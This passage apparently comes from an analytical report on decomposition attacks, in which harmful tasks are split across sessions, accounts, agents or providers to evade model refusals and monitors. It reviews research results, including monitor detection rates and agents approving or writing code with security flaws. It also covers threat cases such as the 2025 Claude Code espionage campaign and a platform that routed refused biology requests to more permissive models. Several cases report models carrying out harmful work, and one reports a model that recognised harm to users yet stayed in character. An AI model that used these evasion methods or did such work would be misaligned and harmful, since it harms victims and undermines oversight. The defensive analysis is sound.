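The results for agents on DecompBench support the same conclusion. On the split tasks, an attacker would have gained about 15 points by switching from the open model GLM-5.3 to GPT-5-mini, the best closed agent, but would have done worse by switching to GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

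In some dangerous fields, the difference between open and closed models is already small. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in 2025 that its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical troubleshooting in biology. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in July 2026 that open models had become extremely useful for various offensive hacking tasks. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

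The main reply is that open models still lag behind closed ones, and splitting lets an attacker exploit that gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones overall, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

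The UK's AI Security Institute studied hacking in more detail in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short, specialised tasks. On simulated attacks with many consecutive steps, it was nearly seven months behind. The institute treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. If it is right, open models are furthest behind on the long tasks that an attacker might most want an agent to help with.

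A lag of a few months can also matter a great deal when progress is uneven. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the open model Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

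Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different tasks. Splitting helps an attacker with tasks that the best models with safeguards can do but the best open models can't. If open models continue to lag by about as much as they have recently, a task stays in that range for perhaps four to ten months. After that, an attacker can give the whole task to an open model. Safeguards against splitting therefore mostly delay attackers, which is valuable if defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses that the newest models can find.

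Even within that range, an attacker can use the strong model's ability only by delegating pieces of the task, and this may not help. GLM-5, for example, did no better on security exercises when it delegated parts of them to GPT-5.2. However, GLM-5 could already solve most of those exercises alone, so they are a weak test of whether delegation helps with harder work.

Brown and colleagues suggest that a guarded model could still be useful to an attacker who has an equally capable open model. The guarded model may run much faster, have better tools, or be good at something the open model does badly. Speed seems the least convincing reason, since attackers can rent fast hardware too. The other two are more plausible for agents, whose success depends a good deal on their tools.

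An attacker can also use the guarded model's answers to improve the open model. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), researchers trained an open model on such answers, and it could then do the harmful work without further help. The provider can notice this attack only while the attacker is collecting the answers.

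## Attacks spread across sessions, accounts and agents

When an attacker spreads the subtasks over separate sessions, accounts or agents, only the orchestrator has the full goal. Each agent, and any monitor that reads one context at a time, has access to only a fragment of it.

The separation also hinders the attacker. An agent that hasn't been told the purpose of its work may leave out an essential detail, and the orchestrator then has to detect the gap and send another request.

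Agents doing legitimate work lose information in the same way. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, had agents check customers for a simulated bank and counted how often they failed to pass on facts that mattered under the bank's rules. When an orchestrator delegated to specialised agents, the open model Qwen2.5-32B dropped 22 of the 26 relevant facts it had discovered and needed to pass on. GPT-4.1-mini dropped 1 of 18. A single agent dropped none because it had no handovers to make. The counts are small, and the agents handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish, so the exact rates are unreliable. But if better models write better handovers, distributed attacks should get easier as models improve.

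### A weak model directing stronger agents

In their 2026 study of distributed attacks, Brown and colleagues gave the full objective to gpt-oss-120b, which assigned jobs to GPT-5.2 agents and combined their results. A separate tool periodically checked whether the exercise was solved.

The test used ten hard exercises from Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks. In a standard agent setup, gpt-oss-120b solved none of them. When it directed ten GPT-5.2 agents, it solved 36.7 percent with the purpose of each job disguised and 40.0 percent without the disguise. That difference is a third of one exercise, so the disguise reduced the attacker's success little or not at all. GPT-5.2 did the undisguised work about as well, which suggests that the disguise helped the attacker get past the monitor but hardly helped it avoid refusals.

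The success rate fell to 20.0 percent with 20 agents instead of ten. This may be because a weak orchestrator struggles to combine so many partial results, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The jump from zero also overstates GPT-5.2's contribution, because gpt-oss-120b got a more elaborate setup at the same time as stronger helpers. A run in which gpt-oss-120b directed copies of itself would separate the two effects, but the published results don't include one.

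Distributing the work helps an attacker conceal it, but the attack then seems to succeed noticeably less often. When gpt-oss-120b sent GPT-5.2 subtasks one by one in a single conversation, it succeeded in 63.9 percent of runs on a set of twelve exercises. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 44.4 percent when it received the same exercises directly. The distributed test appears to have used ten of those twelve exercises. If so, the single-conversation attack succeeded in at least 57 percent of runs on those ten, even if it always solved the other two.

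### How much a standard monitor misses

To measure how well distributing an attack hides it, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read each agent's context and judge whether the agent was doing cybersecurity work or ordinary software work. At modest false-positive rates, this monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation but only about 20 percent of the distributed ones.

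The monitor also flagged distributed attacks later, typically after at least twice as many actions as in a single-conversation attack. On average, it stopped single-conversation attacks while the attacker was still gaining access, but a distributed attack could carry out essentially the whole exploit first. An alarm that late may help an investigator, but it doesn't prevent much of the harm.

The 20 percent figure needs care because the same study also reports a much better result for a standard monitor. When the researchers hid distributed attacks among ten times as many harmless conversations, the monitor caught 75.0 percent of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 2.72 percent. With a hundred times as many harmless conversations, it caught 55 percent, with a false-positive rate of 1.47 percent.

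How catches are counted may explain most of this. In the tests with background traffic, an attack counts as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests. If a monitor has a 20 percent chance of catching each of six harmful requests, independently of the others, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent.

Catching one piece does not necessarily stop the attack, though. A monitor that keeps no record of the other accounts cannot connect the blocked job to a larger task, and the orchestrator can try again from a new account. Brown and colleagues therefore built a monitor that links accounts.

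A real service might do better or worse than 20 percent. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, fairly old model, and a stronger one might detect more. But the test was easier than real monitoring because the model only had to recognise the subject of the work.

### Files and records that outlast the session

Two sessions that share no conversation may still share a computer. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's execution context, which disappears when the session ends, from its persistent artifacts, such as files and database records. Logs and code repositories also persist. Some agents keep a memory on disk as well. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents that write notes during one conversation and load them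 at the start of the next.

For example, one agent might collect staff birthdays in a spreadsheet on Monday, and another might use it to print cards on Tuesday. The second agent finds a list of dates but no record of who wanted it or why. *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*, from June 2026, calls this missing history the "provenance gap" and shows that attackers can exploit it, because harm may emerge long after the steps that made it possible.

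Restoring the history can help a great deal. Liao, Pan and colleagues studied attackers who plant instructions in "skills", add-on packages that teach an agent a particular job. One skill leaves something harmful in a file, and another uses it in a later session. These attacks succeeded 46.7 to 77.4 percent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers built a defence that tells the agent where a file came from and has an independent reviewer check actions before the agent takes them. Across three agent programs, the defence cut the attack success rate from 69.5 to 10.9 percent. The agents also completed 87.5 percent of their legitimate tasks, up from 79.6 percent without the defence.

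This result is encouraging but may not carry over to decomposition attacks. The user in these tests is innocent, so the defence can point out that a skill added something the user never asked for. When the user is the attacker, an accurate history shows that the user requested the file, which is suspicious only if the system connects that request with the user's others. The attackers in these tests also couldn't adapt their skills to the defence.

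### Security flaws built up from routine tickets

Companies often assign work to coding agents through tickets, which are short descriptions of requested changes. In MOSAIC-Bench, the attacker is someone who can write tickets, such as a malicious employee. The agent works on each ticket in a new session, and the changes from earlier sessions remain in the code repository.

Steinberg and Gal tested nine coding agents on their 199 chains of three tickets. The rate at which agents produced exploitable applications ranged from 53.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 85.9 percent for GPT-5.3, with a median of about 65 percent. The agents refused only twice across all runs.

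Four of the agents produced exploitable code in 0 to 20.4 percent of cases when they received the whole change in one request. The Claude agents mostly refused. The GPT agents mostly wrote a safe version, which is arguably better because it also helps a customer who asked for something dangerous by mistake. Splitting the request into three tickets defeated both behaviours. An agent can't correct a flaw that depends on a ticket it hasn't read yet, but the attacks often worked even when the agent kept its memory of all three.

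A company would normally review the code before using it. Steinberg and Gal gave the finished changes to ten reviewing models and told them to review the changes as a senior engineer would. Every change contained a confirmed flaw, but the reviewers approved 24.8 percent of them on average. The best reviewer approved 9.5 percent and the worst 38.2 percent.

These reviewers saw all three changes combined, while many real reviewers approve each ticket separately and so have less information. However, the approval rate for flaws in general may well be lower, because Steinberg and Gal had curated the chains against reviewers with the same ordinary instructions.

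Better instructions helped more than a larger model did. When told to examine the code like a penetration tester, someone paid to break into systems, five of the reviewers approved only 3.0 to 17.6 percent of the flawed changes. Even Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model that costs about a tenth of a cent per review, caught 88.4 percent. It also objected to 4.6 percent of 608 real changes from GitHub, which would annoy a busy team but might be tolerable for sensitive code.

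If we treat writing and review as independent, the median agent and the average reviewer would let about 16 percent of the chains through. With the best penetration-test reviewer, about 2 percent would get through. These figures don't measure how often real tickets lead to flaws, because the researchers selected chains that work. Attackers could also write new chains to get past the stricter reviewers, but the researchers didn't test this.

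### Harm that leaves and harm that stays

In the security exercises, the user takes the pieces away and assembles them elsewhere, while in the ticket chains the pieces accumulate in a shared system, such as a company's code repository.

With extracted harm, the defender never holds the finished product. Brown and colleagues built a distributed attack that collected the results in a database on the attacker's side. The provider had only the separate conversations and would have had to infer the goal from them, with all the difficulties of judging intent from ambiguous requests.

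Deposited harm leaves something that a defender can inspect whole, such as a web application with a security flaw, so the requester's intent matters much less. A reviewer can test the application without knowing whether the flaw was deliberate, who wrote the tickets, how many sessions the work took or whether the requests looked suspicious. The company therefore has a chance to find the flaw even if an honest manager might have written every ticket.

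The owner of the system is usually the one who can inspect the work. The AI provider may see only the parts of a repository that the agent reads, but the owner may not know that an attack is possible. Inspection also has to happen before the damage. Software teams have a pause between writing code and releasing it, but there is no such pause after an agent sends a payment or an email.

Some of what an attack leaves behind is also hard to recognise. An inspector may recognise a malicious program because it tries to exploit a web application, but a falsified ledger may look like any other unless the inspector has an independent record to compare it with. A single attack can both steal data and leave something harmful behind, as when an intruder copies a company's files and leaves altered accounts and log entries.

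### When the agent system does the splitting

Many agent systems normally split tasks between agents, because specialised agents often do the work better. Suppose an employee asks such a system to put the staff birthdays on the office website. One agent fetches the personnel records, another arranges the dates and a third publishes the page. Each step is routine, but together the agents publish personal data that company policy may protect.

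In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary-sounding requests in finance, information security and human resources. The orchestrator, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, turned each request into a three-step plan. In 10 of 14 scenarios (71 percent), the plan met the researchers' criteria for a successful attack. Language models simulated the whole process, and no agent ran a real business system.

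The evidence that each step was harmless is weak. Two guard models flagged none of the 42 steps, but another, WildGuard, flagged 16. (It also flagged 7 of 24 steps from harmless plans, so it was a poor detector.) More seriously, when the researchers had a language model score the steps separately, it found a suspicious step in at least 12 of the 14 scenarios. Only one scenario passed their test for a violation that appears only when the steps are combined, and it wasn't among the ten successes. The scoring model was oversensitive, since it also flagged 36 percent of the plans that complied with policy. Still, Ahad and colleagues concede that none of their cases is a pure example of what the paper's title describes.

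They also report that checking the complete plan with a language model and a set of data-flow rules flagged all ten attacks and none of eight harmless plans. The detection result is circular, because a scenario counted as a successful attack only if the same model had already judged the plan unsafe. The result for harmless plans comes from a small sample and is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 30 percent.

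Such cases are closely related to decomposition attacks but probably don't belong in the same class. A filter that checks only single steps can miss both. But here the requester, perhaps an employee who means no harm, submits the whole request at once instead of splitting it to avoid a refusal, and the system accepts it. The defender's own orchestrator then does the splitting, whereas Pramod and colleagues allow for a user or an outside agent to organise it. This makes defence easier, because the defender has the complete plan before any agent starts work.

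Checking the plan early seems wise, because splitting a task can remove information that nobody recovers later. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave computer-using agents 300 tasks with harmless instructions but a hidden danger, such as a phishing page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something harmful in 73.0 percent of the tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7 percent when a GPT-5 orchestrator gave it subtasks.

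The researchers then retested 43 tasks that Claude had refused when working alone but carried out under the orchestrator. The retest produced harm in 27.9 percent of tasks when Claude received the original instructions, and in 79.1 percent when it received the complete list of subtasks instead. Claude could read the entire list at once, so a lack of access to the other pieces can't explain the difference. Asking Claude to reconstruct the original instruction from the list didn't reduce the harm, which occurred in 86.1 percent of cases. The typical effect is probably smaller, because the researchers chose tasks that already showed it. But even a monitor that gathers every piece of an attack may miss its purpose if the pieces no longer contain the clue that would have revealed it.

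Larger pieces preserve more of the task's purpose. On another 80 tasks, the orchestrator refused 15 when it had to hand over each task as a single job, but only 5 when it could split each task into up to ten jobs.

Delegation can also change how agents respond to openly harmful requests. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models 49 such requests, first working alone and then with a second copy of themselves to delegate to. With delegation, full compliance rose from 30.6 to 77.6 percent of tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 22.5 to 36.7 percent for GPT-5, but fell from 20.4 to 4.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

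The increase for GPT-5 may not reflect more harm, because the second copy scored as fully compliant if it carried out whatever instruction it received, and GPT-5 had passed on the harmful purpose in only 2.0 percent of tasks. Ying and colleagues think that GPT-5 often removed only some of the harm, but some of the instructions may have been harmless. The evidence of harm is stronger for DeepSeek. Even if every instruction that it cleaned up was safe, its second copy fully carried out a harmful one in at least 53 percent of tasks. Unlike the models working alone, the delegating models were also under added pressure to finish, which may explain part of the change.

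## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code

The best-documented real case of attackers splitting up work for an AI agent is a hacking campaign from September 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, and the main source is Anthropic's 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, has since given reporters more details. Logan Graham, who leads the team that studies the dangerous abilities of Anthropic's models, added others in sworn testimony to Congress in December 2025.

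### What Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. The company has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its roughly thirty targets, in several countries, included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* gives the number as four.

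Where the attackers got in, Claude collected passwords and internal data and sorted the data by its likely value to an intelligence service. Anthropic has some evidence that the group then passed its continuing access to other teams. The amount of work the attackers left to an agent was new, but they relied mostly on free tools that legitimate security testers also use, and Graham testified that they used no fundamentally new techniques.

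Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the campaign. People chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In a shorter public post, Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from its full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

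### How much of the work the model did

The figure of 80 to 90 percent is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't define what it is a percentage of. In the full report, it is a share of "tactical work", while in the public post it is a share of the whole campaign. Graham described it as a share of the work that people used to do.

The choice of total matters because the attackers also had to build the software that ran the campaign. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein says that people did this part and that it was the hardest. He estimates that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, but says it was "not fully automatic".

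This also complicates Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks. Such a group would first need the software, which well-funded professionals built. But software is easy to copy, so this obstacle may not last.

Anthropic's evidence for the model's autonomy comes partly from the speed of the requests. Its public post originally gave a peak rate of thousands of requests per second, but a day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A person can't type that fast, but a simple script can easily send requests at that rate. The speed is therefore evidence that the process was automated, but it doesn't show how many decisions the attackers left to Claude. Anthropic also observed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining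 things to a human reader. This is better evidence of autonomy than the speed, but it is still indirect.

Claude's mistakes limited what the attackers could delegate. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to spend time checking its results. According to Klein, Claude didn't move from surveying a target to testing its defences until a person had reviewed the survey. Some of the human decision points were probably for quality control, and attackers may need fewer of them as models become more reliable.

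### Splitting and the false claim

The attackers got Claude to cooperate in two ways. They split the work into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, while software outside the model kept track of each attack, decided when to move to the next stage and combined the results of many sessions. They also lied about the purpose, claiming to work for real security companies that were testing their defences.

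The attackers split the work to hide its purpose, and they also lied to give the model a false one. A model that believes the lie may recognise that it is breaking into a network and continue anyway, because companies hire people to test their security this way. This makes the lie closer to a jailbreak than to a decomposition attack, though Anthropic uses the word "jailbreaking" for both the lie and the splitting.

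Anthropic's accounts differ on which method mattered more. The full report's passage on how the attackers persuaded Claude to take part mentions only the lie, which it calls "the key". The public post mentions splitting first and then the lie. In his written testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham says the attackers deceived the model "in some instances". They then spread the work over many accounts, each using a separate instance of Claude for part of an attack.

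Splitting the attacks into jobs can't have hidden their purpose from every instance of Claude. Anthropic writes that Claude carried out individual jobs without access to the broader malicious context, but also that the attackers' software used Claude to divide the attacks into jobs. An instance that divided up an attack must have been given at least its outline. Claude also kept files on the stolen passwords and the progress of each attack so that work could resume after an interruption. Any session that read those files would have had strong evidence of the attack.

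Some of the jobs also don't fit the definition of a harmless subtask well. Trying stolen passwords on one system after another is acceptable only if the owner has agreed to it, and the attackers' lie implied that the owner had. Some of the splitting may not have been meant to deceive, since anyone attacking thirty organisations at once would need many sessions to keep the work organised.

The lie was therefore probably more important for the openly intrusive jobs. Splitting would have made the lie easier to believe, since no single job revealed the scale of the operation. It also made the campaign harder for Anthropic to notice. Measuring the effects of the lie and of splitting would require giving Claude the same jobs with and without the lie, both one at a time and all together. Anthropic has the records to attempt this, but its report doesn't include such a comparison.

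Researchers often cite the case as an example of splitting without mentioning the attackers' lie. Kothamasu and colleagues, for instance, say only that the attackers divided the work into phases and subtasks across many interactions. The campaign is good evidence that real attackers split tasks for agents, but it doesn't show that splitting would have worked by itself.

### How Anthropic found the campaign

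The full report contains little about detection except that the sustained activity eventually triggered it. Graham gave more detail to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for hacking, along with YARA rules, which security teams commonly use to recognise malicious software by searching for known patterns. One of these automated systems raised an alert within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm, and people began investigating immediately.

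The investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as they identified them. Each account had done only part of the work, so they must have connected evidence from different accounts. Brown and colleagues describe the discovery as "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions", which seems right for the investigation but may not be how the first alert arose. Anthropic hasn't said whether the system that raised the alert was examining one session or several, so a single careless request might have been enough to trigger it.

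If Claude did some of the planning, Anthropic's records contained more of the plan than the separate jobs revealed. A provider would not have this advantage if the orchestrator ran elsewhere.

Detection took two weeks, a long time when an agent can finish a stage of an attack in a few hours. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken so long. Graham said the attackers had used a private network to disguise where their traffic came from, split the attack into parts that looked harmless, and deceived the model. The report doesn't date the successful intrusions, so it is impossible to tell whether a faster alert would have prevented them.

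Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and expanded its detection to cover similar behaviour. In November 2025 it was still building prototypes of systems that detect autonomous attacks early and developing new ways to investigate large distributed operations. These two measures address the weakness that splitting exploits most directly. Anthropic published no figures on how well any of the changes worked.

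### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that other organisations can search for in their own records. He also said that existing tools could detect the techniques it described. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with, but didn't want to make them public.

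This reply answers the worry that potential victims had no warning, at least for organisations with such agreements, but it doesn't help outsiders verify the story. Anthropic seems to have become more open since then. Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company's September 2026 threat report does include indicators.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had sped up, which ordinary tools could have done as well, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. Anthropic's report addresses only reliability in any depth, and it gives no error rate. The Debrief, in *Anthropic's first autonomous AI hack claim exposes the new front*, noted that Anthropic had released no full prompts, logs or transcripts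 and hadn't named the targets.

The missing details allow quite different descriptions of the campaign. Anthropic calls it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The House Committee on Homeland Security calls it "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The committee's wording fits the evidence better, since people made decisions during the campaign and put work into the software.

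The attribution to China is also disputed. The original report gave no basis for it, but Klein and Graham later offered evidence. The group's network infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese operations, and its targets matched known Chinese interests. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, including lunch breaks, and stopped for holidays. Working hours are weak evidence, since they suggest a time zone rather than an employer and are easy to fake. The infrastructure overlap could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it, and Klein said there was more evidence he couldn't disclose.

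Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built something private. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Graham thought they had probably chosen Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and Fox Business reported at the time, in *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, that no independent agency had confirmed it.

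### What Anthropic was in a position to know

Anthropic's account is most reliable on what passed through its own systems. The company has records of the attackers' requests and Claude's responses, so there is little reason to doubt that the campaign happened or that the attackers split up the work. Anthropic also admitted an embarrassing failure of its safeguards, which makes the basic story more credible.

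Anthropic knows much less about what the human operators did because, as it acknowledges, it can see only the use of Claude. If the operators spent days writing software, checking results by hand or using another company's model, little of that would appear in Anthropic's records. Its estimate that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort is therefore less certain than its description of Claude's part, and could easily be too low.

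Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the case. A story about an agent doing the work of ten hackers is good advertising for the agent. In his testimony, Graham used the campaign to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy the company already supported. These interests are a reason to want outside confirmation of the two claims that support them most, the degree of autonomy and the attribution, though they don't make the account false.

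Later citations can seem to provide such confirmation without adding independent evidence. For example, *FragBench* (2026), a test of attacks split across sessions, lists the campaign as "directly observed" and repeats the figure of 80 to 90 percent, but the observer was Anthropic.

A company can also report only the campaigns it detects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's published cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical misuse. Attackers who split their work well enough to avoid every alert would not appear in such a report, so the 2025 case can't show how often splitting succeeds.

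## Task splitting in other threat reports

AI developers and security firms publish threat reports on misuse they have discovered and usually tried to stop. Several describe people who split harmful work into steps for an AI system, as the operators of the Claude Code espionage campaign did. However, most people write software or run a business in small steps, so someone who works that way may hide a harmful goal without trying to avoid a refusal. Other attackers describe the task openly and lie about having permission. Linking requests could expose a goal that is scattered among them, but it does little against false claims of permission.

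The newest reports mostly show that splitting tasks has become easy. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work autonomously. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which the group published two weeks earlier, advises on defending against intrusions that use such frameworks. These frameworks divide an attack among agents because doing so is efficient, so their use is weak evidence that an attacker wanted to avoid refusals.

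### Splitting to avoid refusals

The best evidence of intent is a refusal followed by smaller requests towards the same goal. In one such case, described in Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, an Iranian actor wanted software for spying on people inside Iran, including fake login pages and a program that recorded keystrokes. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the actor split the projects into ordinary-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Claude helped write and test the software, though the actor didn't use it to run live attacks.

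A refusal rate of nine in ten is close to that of most agents on whole tasks in DecompBench. Anthropic gives no figure for the divided requests, so we can't tell whether refusals fell as sharply as they did in DecompBench. Splitting may not explain everything the actor obtained, since a keystroke recorder isn't ordinary web development. The actor used free accounts under 16 one-person organisations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether different accounts handled different parts of the work, or how it found the accounts.

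In a more alarming case from the same report, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group concealed the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic discovered the activity during an internal investigation of suspected weapons development and banned the accounts. By then the group had built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude.

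The group in this case probably divided some of the work simply to manage it well. It ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. A company building harmless software might divide its work the same way.

Anthropic also writes that the people in all four of its weapons-development cases split their work across sessions to conceal their programs, but it gives details only for the Yemeni group. In another of the cases, it linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing attack drones. Eight of those accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work, so an actor with several accounts isn't necessarily carrying out a distributed attack.

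In an older case, users also seem to have made smaller requests after a refusal. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts whose users were trying to develop malware, including programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers, and connected them to a Russian-language operator who managed several accounts. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, Russian-language operators in OpenAI's report asked for coding help step by step after direct requests had failed. Using several accounts could have hidden the connection between the steps or been a precaution against bans. OpenAI had some outside evidence of who was responsible, because it saw the accounts' users posting about their work in a Telegram channel for criminal groups.

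Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit, is the real case most similar to the distributed attacks that researchers have built. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, described it in August 2026. The toolkit could take an operation from studying a target to securing lasting access without human help. It had more than a dozen agents with narrow roles and 15 written playbooks for separate stages, and no agent held the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

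Talos regards task splitting as the toolkit's main way of evading safeguards. The operators also favoured neutral wording in their instructions, which supports this reading, since neutral wording doesn't make agents more efficient. But Talos doesn't say which models the toolkit used. If some of them had no safeguards, the lack of refusals is weak evidence that splitting evades safeguards.

### Dividing the work between providers

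If one model refuses a request, an attacker can send it to another. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had added a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

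The platform could pass a refused request whole to another provider, so this isn't decomposition in the strict sense. But a refusal achieves little when another provider will accept the same request. Refused requests are also useful evidence, since a blocked request exposed the platform.

The operator returned within days of Anthropic banning the accounts. The developer then changed the service to route biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject reached Claude. If the change worked, Anthropic would stop receiving the kind of requests that had prompted its investigation. Claude wrote much of the code for this subtask, which looked harmless because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

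Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a lone hacker in Taiwan who used twelve agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The confirmed victims include universities and emergency services, from which the hacker took medical and personal data. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness, so the hacker gave the offensive work to local models with their refusals removed. Jones and colleagues had tested a similar division of labour in 2024.

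BOSSAI and Hephaestus both gave their agents separate roles, but only the BOSSAI operator met much resistance. The most likely reason is that the BOSSAI operator asked for attacks more openly, though the two systems may also have used different models. Either way, giving agents separate roles does little to hide a harmful purpose if one role is plainly to break into computers.

Attackers often use several models for a more mundane reason, which is that models have different abilities. An operator might therefore combine them even if none of them ever refused anything. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that attackers increasingly combine models. In one case, a probably Russian influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a Chinese influence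 operator who also used more than one model.

A network of dating apps that Anthropic investigated in April 2026 divided its work among three AI models and paid human workers. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the human workers, and a third model made images. The instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the business was deceiving its customers. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised harm to the user in its reasoning but stayed in character.

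Each company that supplied a model saw only part of what the system did. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers, which is probably the only way for any of them to learn the rest.

### Ordinary work that hides its purpose

Some harmful projects consist almost entirely of routine office work. In another case in Anthropic's report, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic says such activity is hard to detect because each request seems mundane.

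But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The manager concealed the final customer in emails to suppliers, but apparently made little effort to deceive Claude. So this was probably not a decomposition attack, even though the individual requests looked like the pieces of one.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which accounts running an influence operation asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help extracting usernames and formatting worksheets. These accounts also had it edit work reports that discussed how the operation kept itself secret.

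People who aren't thinking about refusals have little reason to hide their purpose, so they may well state it somewhere. A provider that connects their requests might then read the goal directly, without having to infer it from the pieces. A stated goal is also a rough sign that someone didn't split the task to avoid refusals, although a careless attacker could state it too.

A Chinese-speaking espionage group in Anthropic's report illustrates the test. Its lead agent divided the work of studying and exploiting targets among many other agents. The group seems to have split the work mainly for speed rather than to hide the goal, because it saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that later sessions could pick up where earlier ones had stopped. An attacker who wanted each session to know as little as possible would be unlikely to share that information between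 sessions.

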